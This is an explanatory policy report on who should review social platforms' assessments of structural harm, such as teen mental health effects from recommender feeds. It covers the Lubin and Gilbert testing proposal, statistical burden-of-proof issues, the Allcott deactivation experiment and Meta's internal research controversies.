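# Who should review platforms' assessments of structural harm: the company, outside auditors or government

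## What structural harm is and what reviewing an assessment of it involves

Social networks, video services and search engines serve hundreds of millions of people, and software called a recommender system picks most of what each person sees. It ranks posts, clips or products for each user, largely by how long people linger, what they finish and what they share. Parents, public health officials and researchers have blamed these services for harm to whole groups of users, such as worse mental health among teenagers or falling trust in institutions. Lawmakers and campaigners increasingly want companies to study such harm and write down what they find. Someone then has to judge whether the study is any good and whether the company must change its product. That could be the company itself, an outside auditor or the government.

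### Acute and structural harm

*Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023), a proposal for limiting platforms' harm to public health, distinguishes acute harm from structural harm. Acute harm is done by one identifiable act in a short time, while structural harm builds up in a defined population through repeated exposure to a product or system.

In a hypothetical case, a stranger messages a fifteen-year-old girl to say he knows where she goes to school. The harm involves one sender, one message and one victim, and it is done by the evening. A moderator can read the message, compare it with the platform's rules, delete it and close the sender's account.

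Suppose fifteen-year-old girls linger on clips of slimmer, richer, more popular girls, so a video feed's ranking software shows them more. No clip breaks a rule, and most are cheerful. Six months later, girls who use the feed score slightly worse on a mood questionnaire than similar girls who don't. No single sender caused this harm, and nobody can find it by watching the clips. It shows up only as a difference between groups, because any one girl could have had a bad month for other reasons.

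A small effect can still be a large harm. If a feed causes depression in one user in a hundred and ten million teenagers use it, 100,000 teenagers become depressed, and hardly any of them could prove that the feed was the cause. Averages can also hide harm. Lubin and Gilbert warn that the worst of it will often fall on a subgroup while the figure for all users looks fine, which is why the definition requires a defined population.

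When Lubin and Gilbert were writing, people disagreed about whether real feeds do this. *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (2023), their shorter article, contrasts the US Surgeon General's warning about systemic harm with the *Washington Post* editorial board's view that the results were not in. It calls the evidence circumstantial, although their longer paper says that research has already convincingly shown effects on mental health and trust. The inconsistency is understandable, because outsiders have very limited access to the platforms, and the platforms have little reason to run the trial that would settle the matter.

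*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) summarises a taxonomy that sorts harms by what goes wrong, into representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social-system harms. Lubin and Gilbert's distinction concerns how the damage comes about, and so how anyone could detect it. Structural harm can also occur without a feed. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) traces emotional harms of conversational AI to a loop in which the system infers a user's feelings and provokes new ones. The loop runs over a long relationship, so the transcript of any one evening might look harmless.

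### Why content moderation cannot settle it

Content moderation means checking individual posts against written rules and removing those that break them. Ranking software then builds a queue for each viewer from the remaining posts, records how the viewer reacts, and keeps reordering the queue in response. Moderators control which posts the software can show, but not how it ranks them or adjusts to viewers' reactions.

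Suppose comparing themselves with others lowers the girls' mood, and low mood makes them scroll for longer. Software that maximises viewing time will then count the extra scrolling as success and show them more of the same content. Lubin and Gilbert argue that perfect moderation would not change this.

Some evidence suggests that a platform's system matters separately from the material on it. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* describes a study of how three platforms' recommenders handled far-right content. YouTube's amplified extreme content, while Reddit's and Gab's did not. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary moderation campaign for a social good. The ranking software adapted to how users behaved during the campaign, and the platform became more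 engaging, an effect that outlasted the campaign. The experiment mainly measured engagement, not wellbeing, so it does not prove harm. It does show that a well-meant measure can change the whole system in a way its designers did not intend, and a check on the campaign's immediate results would have missed that change.

*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by the research institute Data & Society, points out that an algorithmic system can do as much damage by working exactly as specified as by failing. Facial recognition may send an innocent person to jail through a false match, but it may keep people away from a protest even when it is accurate. A feed that maximises viewing time but lowers users' mood is also working as specified, so engineers have no fault to fix.

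### What an assessment contains

An impact assessment is a documented study of the harm a product may cause, how likely and serious that harm is, and what the company is doing about it. Data & Society treats an "impact" as a measurable stand-in for a harm. In a hiring program, the impact might be different error rates for men and women, while the harm is that a woman unfairly loses a job. In the feed example, the impact is a gap in questionnaire scores and the harm is the girls' misery.

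The effects an assessment describes can be very different from the harm they stand in for. In 2018 Facebook hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, from which more than half a million Rohingya had fled. The consultants interviewed roughly 60 people and described effects on rights such as security, privacy and standard of living, but Data & Society notes that their report never uses the word "refugee".

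Measuring a product's impact also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if the product had been absent or different. For a feed, that means comparing people who had it with similar people who did not, ideally after assigning them at random. Without such a comparison, even a lot of data is of little use. Lubin and Gilbert liken this to having the outcomes of a drug trial without knowing which patients took the drug and which took the placebo.

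Adjudication comes after all this and means deciding whether the assessment is sound, whether the harm it shows is acceptable, and what must happen next. Lubin and Gilbert lay out nine administrative steps for a testing regime but say they do not specify where or how adjudication occurs.

### The separate jobs inside "review"

People who argue over who should review these assessments often have different jobs in mind. There are at least six.

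Someone must choose which harms to study, since a study of teenage mood will not detect a loss of trust in elections. Someone must then decide how to measure each harm and set the trigger, the measured level at which the company has to act. These decisions are only partly technical. A statistician can estimate that a feed pushes one girl in a hundred past a clinical threshold, and say how certain that estimate is, but has no special authority to say whether one in a hundred is too many.

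Gathering the data is a separate task, and the company has a large advantage in it. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes ranking systems as running on proprietary infrastructure, with no outside access to the models or to the logic that selects candidates for the feed. The next task is to check the analysis, which takes statistical skill and enough access to repeat the work. An assessor without that access must rely on estimates and proxies. Somebody then has to make a decision, and somebody has to enforce it, possibly against a company that doesn't want to comply.

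The work of assessing harm can be divided among different bodies, as it is in older fields such as environmental regulation. Data & Society describes the case of Anadarko, an oil company that in 2014 wanted to drill dozens of gas wells across 1,840 acres of federal land in Wyoming. Congress had already defined much of what counts as environmental damage. Anadarko supplied the engineering plans and hired consultants, who surveyed the air, soil, water and wildlife and compared the plans with a smaller scheme and with no drilling. The federal Bureau of Land Management published the study, took public comments and decided on the permit. Courts can also review assessments, as when judges found the environmental assessment of the Dakota Access oil pipeline inadequate.

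Anadarko chose and paid its own assessor, but the process was more than self-review because a separate body with the power to refuse the permit read the result. Facebook also used outside consultants for its Myanmar assessment, but it alone decided which recommendations to follow. Data & Society borrows the sociologist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. On this view, voluntary audits can be useful, but they are not accountability, because the company is both actor and forum.

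### Three homes for review, and the mixtures

In-house review is done by the company's own employees. The best argument for it is that they know the product, already hold the data, and can change a design before it reaches anyone. Minow and Minow (2023) make a version of this case in *Social Media Companies Should Pursue Serious Self-Supervision — Soon*, with some authority, since Newton Minow once chaired the US Federal Communications Commission. They concede that self-regulation tends to serve the companies, especially established ones, but they thought Congress unlikely to act soon and feared that government regulation would suppress speech. Their forecast about Congress is not an argument against regulators elsewhere. Their concern about speech is more fundamental, though Lubin and Gilbert hope to ease it by regulating measured outcomes rather than individual posts.

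Third-party review is done by a body that is neither the company nor the state. It is appealing because the reviewer need not profit from the product and has no police power over what people say. Americans seem to like the idea. In a 2020 survey cited by Minow and Minow, 47 percent preferred independent boards to review companies' decisions about what may appear on their sites, while 18 percent preferred the companies themselves and 5 percent the federal government. The question was about content, so the results are only a rough guide to opinion on structural harm. "Third party" also covers everyone from a consultant the company pays to a university laboratory it would like to keep out. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini warn that without common standards, a company's claim to have passed an audit is hard to verify. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues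 (2022) examined audits in finance, environmental protection and health and concluded that adopting audits alone is unlikely to make anyone accountable.

In government review, a public body with legal power to demand evidence and order changes reviews the assessment. That power is the argument for government review, because a company can ignore a consultant or overrule its own staff but cannot lawfully ignore a valid order.

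Most working systems combine more than one kind of reviewer. Minow and Minow give the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private American body that licenses and audits securities dealers under rules it writes. A federal agency can review its disciplinary decisions and propose changes to its rules. Handing part of a public review to private people is called delegation. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a scheme by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a researcher on algorithmic audits, in which an independent oversight board would certify auditors and set their standards. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms assess their own "systemic risks", independent auditors check the assessments, and the European Commission can follow up.

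Any of these reviewers can be captured, meaning that they drift towards the interests of those they review. This can happen without bribery, because an auditor wants next year's contract, an official may hope for a job in the industry, and both depend on the company to explain how the product works. Minow and Minow note that dominant companies can capture public regulators as well as private bodies, and Data & Society observes that even formally independent assessors may soften their findings to protect their reputation with industry. Data & Society also describes a less obvious route, in which the law requires companies to show compliance but lets them choose how. An honest reviewer can then end up applying the company's own standard. Independence therefore depends on appointment, pay, career and access to evidence, and a reviewer may be independent in some of these respects but not others.

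### What would entitle a reviewer to be obeyed

Even if a reviewer is competent and honest, the company, or users who like the feed as it is, could fairly ask what gives the reviewer the right to decide. Political theorists call this legitimacy. For Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, legitimating arguments must establish a moral duty to obey collective decisions even when they go against one's own preferences. He finds two such arguments in Lincoln's phrases. In "government by the people", decisions bind because they originate in what the governed want, while in "government for the people" they bind because they serve the common interest by solving problems that the governed cannot solve alone. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added criteria for the process between those wants and the results, which should be effective,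 accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to those with a stake in it.

That gives three tests for a reviewer of platforms. The mandate test is about who authorised the reviewer to judge how much harm is too much. The procedure test is whether the reviewer heard the people affected, gave reasons and can itself be held to account. The results test is whether the harm went down.

Strength on one test does not always make up for weakness on another. Schmidt and Wood (2019) explain in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that scholars often assume good results can make up for a thin mandate, or a strong mandate for poor results. Good procedure cannot make up for a lack of either, but bad procedure can cast doubt on both. All these theorists had governments and the EU in mind, so their tests fit a company's review team only loosely, but the comparison is still instructive. An in-house team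 has no public mandate and would have to rely on its results, but the results of acting on structural harm are slow to appear and hard to measure. Schmidt and Wood consider procedure indispensable when outcomes are indeterminate in the short term.

Six questions turn all this into facts that one can look up for any given arrangement:

1. Who sets the standard? This covers the choice of harms, the measure and the trigger, and it is where a mandate matters most.
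2. Who holds the data, and can anyone else get at it without the company's consent?
3. Who judges whether the assessment is sound and the harm acceptable?
4. Who appoints and pays the judge? The power to dismiss or not to rehire belongs here too.
5. Who sees the result: the company's managers, a regulator, or the public as well?
6. Who can compel change if the company disagrees with the judgement?

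## The 2023 proposal to test platforms for harm to population health

Platforms already run experiments on their users. When engineers change how a feed ranks clips, they usually run an A/B test first, giving the change to a small, randomly chosen share of users and comparing them with users who still have the old version. Because users are assigned at random, a difference between the groups that is too big to be luck must come from the change. *Experiments are the Best Kind of Transparency* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2024) reports that large platforms run hundreds of experiments a week and rarely publish the results. The companies mostly want to know whether people will use the product more.

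Nathaniel Lubin, who directed the Office of Digital Strategy under President Obama, and Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who works on AI ethics, want companies to measure health in the same experiments. Under their proposal, if a new ranking formula made teenage girls watch 2 percent more and feel slightly worse, the product team would get both results in one report. The company could go on maximising whatever it chose as long as no serious harm showed up.

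The 2023 proposal would start with mental health and social trust, partly because tested questionnaires for both already exist. A two-question form screens for depression and a five-question form screens for eating disorders, and pollsters have long asked people whether most others can be trusted. Platforms could ask users these questions in the app, where they already run surveys about advertising and new features.

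The proposal takes nineteenth-century public health as its model. In 1854, decades before germ theory was generally accepted, John Snow traced a London cholera outbreak to a contaminated water pump without knowing what cholera was. An experiment could likewise show that a change to a feed lowers users' mood before anyone understands why.

### Three kinds of test

The simplest test takes place during the launch of a new product, such as a separate video feed. Companies tend to release such products first to a small share of users in a few places, then more widely if people use them enough. Lubin and Gilbert propose adding the health questions at each stage, and testing again after full release if the early groups were too small.

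Most changes are much smaller than that. A team may adjust a feed dozens of times in three months, and no single adjustment is likely to change a depression score. Many teams therefore keep a holdout group, a random set of users who get none of the team's changes for a while, to measure the changes' combined effect. Lubin and Gilbert propose comparing the health of the holdout group with that of other users at least once a quarter. Only the combined effect would have to pass, so a team could offset a slightly harmful change with a helpful one.

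A company can also withhold every product change from some users. Any platform could do this, even one whose teams keep no holdouts of their own, and it would catch harm that arises when different teams' changes interact. But a bad result wouldn't reveal which change caused the harm, so the company would return the whole product to the last version it had tested.

All of these tests compare a newer product with an older one, so they can miss harm that was there from the start. If a feed has lowered girls' mood since it launched, it has also lowered the mood of girls in the holdout group, so comparing the groups would not reveal that harm.

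### Duties by size, and nine steps

A company's duties would grow with its number of monthly users. At 1 million, it would submit a plan for measuring possible structural harms, and at 10 million it would have to collect the data consistently. At 50 million, it would face enforceable assessments every quarter, with separate results for key subgroups. At 100 million, the assessments would become monthly and also cover specific launches within any part of the product that has its own 50 million users. Start-ups would avoid most of the cost but would know what to expect if they grew.

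The rules would apply to recommendations on Netflix, though not to the films, and to generative AI built into large search engines. Lubin and Gilbert expect most products to pass easily. They list nine steps for setting up such a system, whether a company or an outside body runs it:

1. Choose which structural harms to tackle first, according to public urgency and the quality of the available measures.
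2. Define the measures, the trigger and the subgroups that an evaluation must cover.
3. Set the number of users at which review begins.
4. Build the measuring tools, such as surveys in the app.
5. Name evaluators who are independent of the product's developers, and arrange for someone to oversee them.
6. Write the rules on what the company must report.
7. Where a harm needs reducing, track whether the company does enough about it.
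8. Provide for escalation if the company does nothing, or if its measures fail.
9. Revise the harms, measures and triggers as evidence comes in.

### Who would judge the results

No step on the list covers deciding whether a harm needs reducing. Step 7 takes effect after someone has decided that it does, and Lubin and Gilbert deliberately leave open who decides. They wanted a method that a company could adopt voluntarily and a government could impose. They also thought people were arguing about what platforms may legitimately do before anyone had the tools to find out what platforms were doing.

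The 2023 proposal is much firmer about who should analyse the data. Even if a company runs the system itself, the evaluators should come from outside the company and have no financial interest in the result, which probably means universities or non-profit bodies.

Lubin and Gilbert insist on outsiders because many employees who tried to limit harm at the expense of growth later left their companies, not always voluntarily. Hingle and Kamin (2026), in *Making the Case for Actionable Prosocial Design Research*, add a legal reason. Research into healthier design can hurt a company in court if it shows that the company knew about a harm, so an employee who finds one creates a risk for the employer.

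Outside evaluators don't remove this conflict, because the company still runs the experiments. Thorburn and colleagues worry that companies might stop testing for social harm if they had to publish the results, and conclude that outsiders need some power to start experiments. Lubin and Gilbert's proposed duties would partly address this worry, because a large platform could not decline to test. But the duties would cover only changes that could plausibly affect health, such as a new ranking algorithm but not a new button colour. Someone would have to decide which of the many changes in between need testing, and the company knows the most about them.

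Under the proposal, companies would apply the measures but not choose them. Ideally, an expert panel would do that, using criteria that reflect the will of the people affected. The raw data would stay on the company's systems, where only those working on an evaluation could see it, and the public would get a summary of the results. For appointing reviewers, Lubin and Gilbert point to a US Senate bill under which researchers would need official approval. Who would pay is less settled, but Thorburn and colleagues, who sketch a similar law, suggest academic funders, the platforms or both.

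Lubin and Gilbert would ideally like Congress and an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission to help compel platforms to change. They also believe that clear public evidence of harm might be enough to make American companies act, which seems optimistic if the harmful feature is profitable. Thorburn and colleagues, meanwhile, think that legally ordering a platform to re-rank posts, even for a temporary experiment, could violate the First Amendment. Lubin and Gilbert reply that their rules would apply only after harm had been measured and would not stop anyone from speaking, but they concede that the Supreme Court might disagree.

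### Why a trigger does not settle the matter

Even when a trigger is fixed in advance, someone still has to decide whether the harm has reached it. A hypothetical example shows why.

Suppose a regulator sets a trigger of 0.05 standard deviations on a mood questionnaire. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread, and a fall of 0.05 would take a girl from the exact middle of the range to about the 48th percentile. Evaluators need large groups to detect so small a change. Suppose they want an 80 percent chance of noticing it and will accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of users in each group is then:

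n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.05² = 6,272

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. If teenage girls make up 5 percent of users and the company samples at random, each group needs 6,272 ÷ 0.05, or about 125,000 users, to include enough girls. A platform with 100 million users could easily assign 250,000 to the two groups, but a platform with 1 million could not, which is a good reason for duties that rise with size. The company could also sample girls directly, and Lubin and Gilbert recommend such oversampling for groups at risk.

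Now suppose the girls with the new feed score 0.04 lower than the girls without it. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(2 ÷ 6,272), or 0.035, so the data are compatible with a harm from about 0.005 to 0.075. That range includes the trigger of 0.05, so the data can't show whether the true harm is above or below it. The product therefore passes if the reviewer must prove that the harm is above the trigger, but fails if the company must prove that it is below.

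Either rule will produce mistakes. With groups of this size, if the company had to prove its case, a completely harmless feed would fail about one time in five. If the reviewer had to prove its case instead, a feed that did 0.10 of harm, twice the trigger, would pass about one time in five.

Larger groups would reduce both kinds of error, but if the reviewer bears the burden of proof, the company benefits from small, noisy tests. The company has a reason to want larger groups only if it bears the burden itself. To clear a product with an estimated harm of 0.04, it would then need more than about 77,000 girls in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 0.05.

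Whoever writes the rules in step 2 therefore has to decide who bears the burden of proof, as well as what the trigger is. Drug regulators put that burden on the manufacturer. For a feed, the choice depends on whether it is worse to withdraw a harmless feature or keep a harmful one.

### How large the effects are in practice

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) is the best guide to the size of real effects. It reports an experiment about twenty times larger than any earlier one on giving up social media. Before the 2020 US election, the researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27 percent $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest were offered $25 to stay off for the first week only,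 so the experiment measured the effect of five extra weeks away. Before and after, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the improvement is equivalent to 3.8 percent of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so the effect of leaving Facebook was roughly a fifth as large.

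The reported statistics imply an interval of about 0.03 to 0.09 for Facebook and 0.01 to 0.07 for Instagram. Both intervals include the hypothetical trigger of 0.05, so even with an experiment of this size, the outcome for both platforms would have depended on who bore the burden of proof.

These figures are for the effect of giving up an entire product. One quarter's changes to a feed would probably have a much smaller effect, so they might never reach a trigger of 0.05. Detecting a change of 0.01 takes about 157,000 users per group, or 3.1 million if the evaluators sample at random and need to detect the change within a subgroup that makes up 5 percent of users. Only the platforms could run a test that big, which supports Lubin and Gilbert's plan to build on the companies' own experiments.

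The averages also masked differences between groups. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the score by 0.111, while the estimate for every other group was less than half as large. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits Lubin and Gilbert's warning about subgroups. The experiment included nobody under 18, the group lawmakers worry about most.

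Reason (2025), an American magazine, correctly stressed that the Instagram result was not statistically significant after adjustment. Before adjustment, its p-value was 0.016, meaning that if Instagram had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large less than 2 percent of the time. But the researchers had committed to adjusting for all 61 main outcomes of the wider study, most of them political, and the adjusted p-value was 0.14, well above their threshold of 0.05. A non-significant result doesn't show that Instagram is harmless, though.

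Platform reviewers would face the same problem. If they checked ten subgroups every quarter, they would make forty comparisons a year, and about two would look significant by chance. Companies would face false alarms if reviewers didn't adjust for the number of comparisons, but a strict adjustment could hide a real harm to one group. The rules would have to specify in advance which comparisons count.

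The experiment also comes close to the outside evaluation that Lubin and Gilbert want. Meta, which owns both platforms, drew the sample and switched off the accounts, and several of its employees were co-authors. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. But Meta took part voluntarily. Thorburn and colleagues note that such collaborations are rare and let platforms decide which experiments go ahead, an arrangement that critics have called "independence by permission".

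### Objections and replies

Comparing randomly assigned groups works badly when users affect one another. A girl in the holdout group keeps the old feed, but her classmates have the new one. If it makes them more anxious, or makes them post more flattering pictures, she may feel worse too, and the gap between the groups then understates the harm. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that their results might have been different if many people had left at once. They compare their results with a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who used Facebook's spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005. Facebook's arrival lowered students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, an effect about 40 percent larger than that of quitting Facebook in 2020. One would expect a larger effect when a whole campus joins together, but Facebook had no news feed then and its users were students, so the comparison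 is only suggestive.

One reply is to assign whole towns or schools, instead of individuals, to the old or new version. Companies already launch many products area by area, so Lubin and Gilbert's first kind of test could be adapted in this way. The test would need more users, because people in the same town tend to resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. It also wouldn't capture effects on a whole country, such as newspapers changing what they write to do well in the feed.

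Platform experiments typically run for weeks at most, so they can miss harms such as depression or eating disorders, which may take years to develop. The monthly assessments for the largest products would do little about this. Small losses could also accumulate unnoticed. A product that lowered girls' scores by 0.04 every quarter would stay under a trigger of 0.05 each time but lower their scores by 0.16 over a year.

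*Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a sequel about court-ordered assessments, proposes holdouts that last six or twelve months, which would catch much of that slow decline. Because health scores change slowly, the tests would also track earlier signs such as lost sleep, worries about appearance and bad experiences in the app. Outside researchers would survey users over several years to see how these signs relate to later illness. This is a good answer if the early signs predict illness. But a company could learn to improve the signs without improving anyone's health, so the outside surveys would have to continue as long as the tests did.

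Academic ethics boards usually require people's explicit consent before they take part in research, while platforms rely on their terms of service. Lubin and Gilbert propose telling users that they are contributing to evaluations, but not which change is being tested. They recognise the risks and cite as a warning Facebook's experiment, published in 2014, on how emotions spread through its feed.

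The best reply is that the company would test the new feed on these users anyway, and the health questions only measure its effect on them. That is convincing for a short test of a change the company was about to make, but less so for a long holdout or once early results suggest that one group is getting worse, because continuing the test then means knowingly leaving people with the more harmful version. Someone outside the product team would need the power to stop it. Lubin and colleagues would exempt changes that would be unethical to withhold, but they admit that consent in such large studies needs more work.

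Surveys are an imperfect measure. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Allcott and colleagues invited finished the study, and users who answer questions about their mood may differ from those who scroll past. People who know they have given up Facebook may also report feeling better because they expect to. A holdout test largely avoids this last problem, since users needn't know which version they have. Lubin and Gilbert treat surveys as a convenient start and suggest adding other measures, such as sleep data from phones or a tool that asks users which of 25 photographs best matches their mood.

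The companies' usual alternative is to count posts that break their rules, which can give very different results. Lubin and colleagues report that only 0.08 percent of content views on Facebook broke its rules on bullying and harassment, while 11 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said in a survey that they had been bullied in the past week. They present this as a mismatch, and the survey did record experiences that the rules may not cover. But both figures could be accurate, because the first is a share of views and the second is a share of people. At a rate of 0.08 percent, a teenager who sees a thousand posts a week would come across a rule-breaking one most weeks. The share of people matters more when assessing structural harm.

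The hardest objection is that people disagree about what to measure. One of Lubin and Gilbert's own examples casts doubt on their claim that mental health and trust are apolitical. During the pandemic, a non-profit group that Lubin worked with tested public health messages in randomized trials. Some of the most persuasive messages showed nurses describing how people who ignored the rules had made conditions in emergency rooms worse. These messages made viewers more willing to follow health advice but less trusting of other people. Lubin and Gilbert think the gain in compliance was probably worth the loss of trust, and the group later found persuasive messages that didn't reduce trust as much. A platform that promoted the first set would still have counted as harmful on the trust measure, and someone would have had to decide whether better compliance made up for that harm.

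People can also disagree about whose health should count. In *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026), Lubin, an expert witness for the state in that case, argues that the most severe harm falls on a small minority of very heavy users, so the typical user is the wrong person to study. Evidence at the trial showed that the most active 1 percent of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram. Evaluators could study heavy users separately, but they would have to select them by their use before the test, because the new feature might itself turn people into heavy users. If a change slightly helped most teenagers and badly hurt that 1 percent, people could accept the measurements and still disagree about whether to keep it.

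Lubin and Gilbert accept that people will disagree about measures, so they have experts choose provisional ones that can be revised in step 9. But experts have no mandate to weigh serious harm to a few people against a small benefit to many. Lubin and Gilbert suggest that a legislature could supply that mandate, for example by passing a law to limit children's exposure to material that damages their mental health. A company that adopted the system voluntarily would lack that legal mandate and would set its own trigger.

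## Meta's own reviews: internal research, product checks and the Oversight Board

When a company reviews itself, it chooses the measures, holds the data and decides how much harm is too much. Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, is the best-documented example. It employs many social scientists, and leaks and lawsuits have made much of their work public. After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence* describes a catalogue of 31 of Meta's internal studies, compiled by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, a prominent critic of the company, and his colleagues.

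Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers chose most of these documents, so the collection probably makes Meta's findings look worse than they were overall. The studies' designs and numbers are better evidence than remarks in staff chats, which can be misread. School districts suing Meta quote a researcher who called Instagram "a drug", but the researcher testified that this was sarcasm, according to *Meta allegedly buried internal research on social media harms*.

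### The Instagram studies leaked in 2021

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) published findings from documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. According to one slide, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Another slide, from 2019, was headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

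Two weeks later the company released two of the slide decks with its own notes beside each slide. The notes in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explain how the 2019 survey worked. Instagram asked users in six countries whether they had had certain difficult experiences in the past 30 days, on Instagram or elsewhere. Each person got six yes-or-no questions, picked at random from a longer list. People who answered yes to any then got follow-up questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse.

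Fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the follow-up questions about body image. Even in a random sample of 150, a result of one in three would have a margin of error of 7 to 8 percentage points. This sample wasn't random, and the analysts didn't adjust for differences between the people who answered and those who didn't.

Raychoudhury (2021), then head of research, replied for the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that "one in three" referred only to girls who already had body image problems. Of these girls, 22 percent said Instagram made the problems better and 45.5 percent said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among girls who had felt lonely, for example, 51 percent said it helped and 13 percent said it made things worse.

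Raychoudhury was right about the denominator and that a survey of opinions cannot show causation. That limit also applies to the reassuring answers. Neither a lonely girl who says Instagram helped nor a girl who says it hurt knows how she would have felt without it. The girls who benefit may also not be the ones who are harmed, so the benefit doesn't cancel the harm.

The choice of denominator can also make a harm look large or small. The *Journal* reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1 percent of all teenagers in the survey. With 2,605 respondents, that is about 26 people, which is too few for a precise estimate. But 1 percent of all teenage users would still be many people.

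The researchers resented how the company treated their work. One note called the causal language in a headline "myopic". *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for the school districts, quotes a researcher who wrote two of the presentations as saying the company was "absolutely throwing us under the bus". Another researcher objected that the notes on their study made it sound "like I was just guessing". Meta may have been right about the statistics, but its researchers had reason to be more cautious the next time they found a problem.

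The same brief shows how much a survey's result can depend on the wording of its questions. In 2018, Facebook's researchers surveyed 20,000 American users about "problematic use", roughly meaning a loss of control that damages sleep, work or relationships. They classed 3.1 percent as severe cases and another 55 percent as mild ones, and sent the results to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The company later published 3.1 percent as an upper bound on problematic use. In 2019 it revised the questions and surveyed 42,000 people in several countries, and the figure was 12.5 percent.

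The problem hadn't necessarily quadrupled, since both the questions and the countries had changed. But a company that chooses its own measure can publish the lower figure and withhold the higher one. When the *Journal* reported on this work, Raychoudhury (2021) replied in *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research* that problematic use is not the same as addiction and that the company had a team working on it.

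### Project Mercury

In late 2019, Facebook's researchers designed Project Mercury, a study that could show cause and effect. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who kept using the platforms. The measurement firm Nielsen would help, and the researchers would combine surveys with the platforms' logs and data on how people used their phones. They considered this design much better than those of outside studies.

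According to the school districts' brief, people in a pilot who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. Meta then halted the project, arguing internally that negative press coverage had biased the answers. Some staff disagreed. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco firm that had hidden evidence about cigarettes.

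Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that Meta's spokesman Andy Stone gave a different account. Stone wrote that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, and that this shows nothing about the platform's actual effect. According to LegalReader, Stone also said that Mercury was a pilot for more complex research, meant to overcome such "expectation effects", and that Meta stopped it because it had not overcome them.

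This is a serious objection to any study that asks people to give up Facebook. Pilots exist partly to find such flaws, and a company doesn't have to finish every study it starts. The brief's account of Mercury also gives no sample size or effect size, so outsiders can't tell how strong the result was.

But Meta could have used holdout tests, which largely avoid this problem, although they can't measure the effect of giving up Facebook altogether. Despite the flaw, Meta also took part in the larger deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues before the 2020 election, weeks after the date on Mercury's pilot slides. The two projects differed in who controlled publication. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company had no authority to restrict the findings of the election research. No outside academic had that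 protection in Mercury, and the public learned of its results five years later from a lawsuit.

In December 2020, US senators asked Facebook whether it could determine if heavier use by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression. Facebook answered "No." The school districts' lawyers call this a lie. The answer may have been literally defensible because the senators had asked specifically about teenage girls, but it didn't disclose that Facebook had recently run an experiment on depression and its own product. In the 2026 *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*, the federal judge declined to rule for the companies without a trial, but that ruling doesn't establish that the allegations are true.

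### How Meta changed its research after the leak

The day after the *Journal*'s story on teenage girls, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether the company should change its approach to research on social issues. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* describes the email, which a court unsealed in 2026. Zuckerberg wrote that Apple seemed to do very little such research and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them", while Facebook studied its problems and got more criticism.

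At least two executives wanted to continue. Javier Olivan, who ran central products, called it the responsible thing to do, but suggested limiting the work to areas where a problem clearly correlated with the company's products. Another executive, Guy Rosen, set out options ranging from centralising the teams doing sensitive research, which would make access easier to control, to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives chose to centralise the teams.

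Zuckerberg had identified a real flaw in voluntary review, since a competitor that doesn't look for harm has no findings to leak. That is a good argument for requiring every large platform to do the research, but tighter control over who can see the results does nothing to help users.

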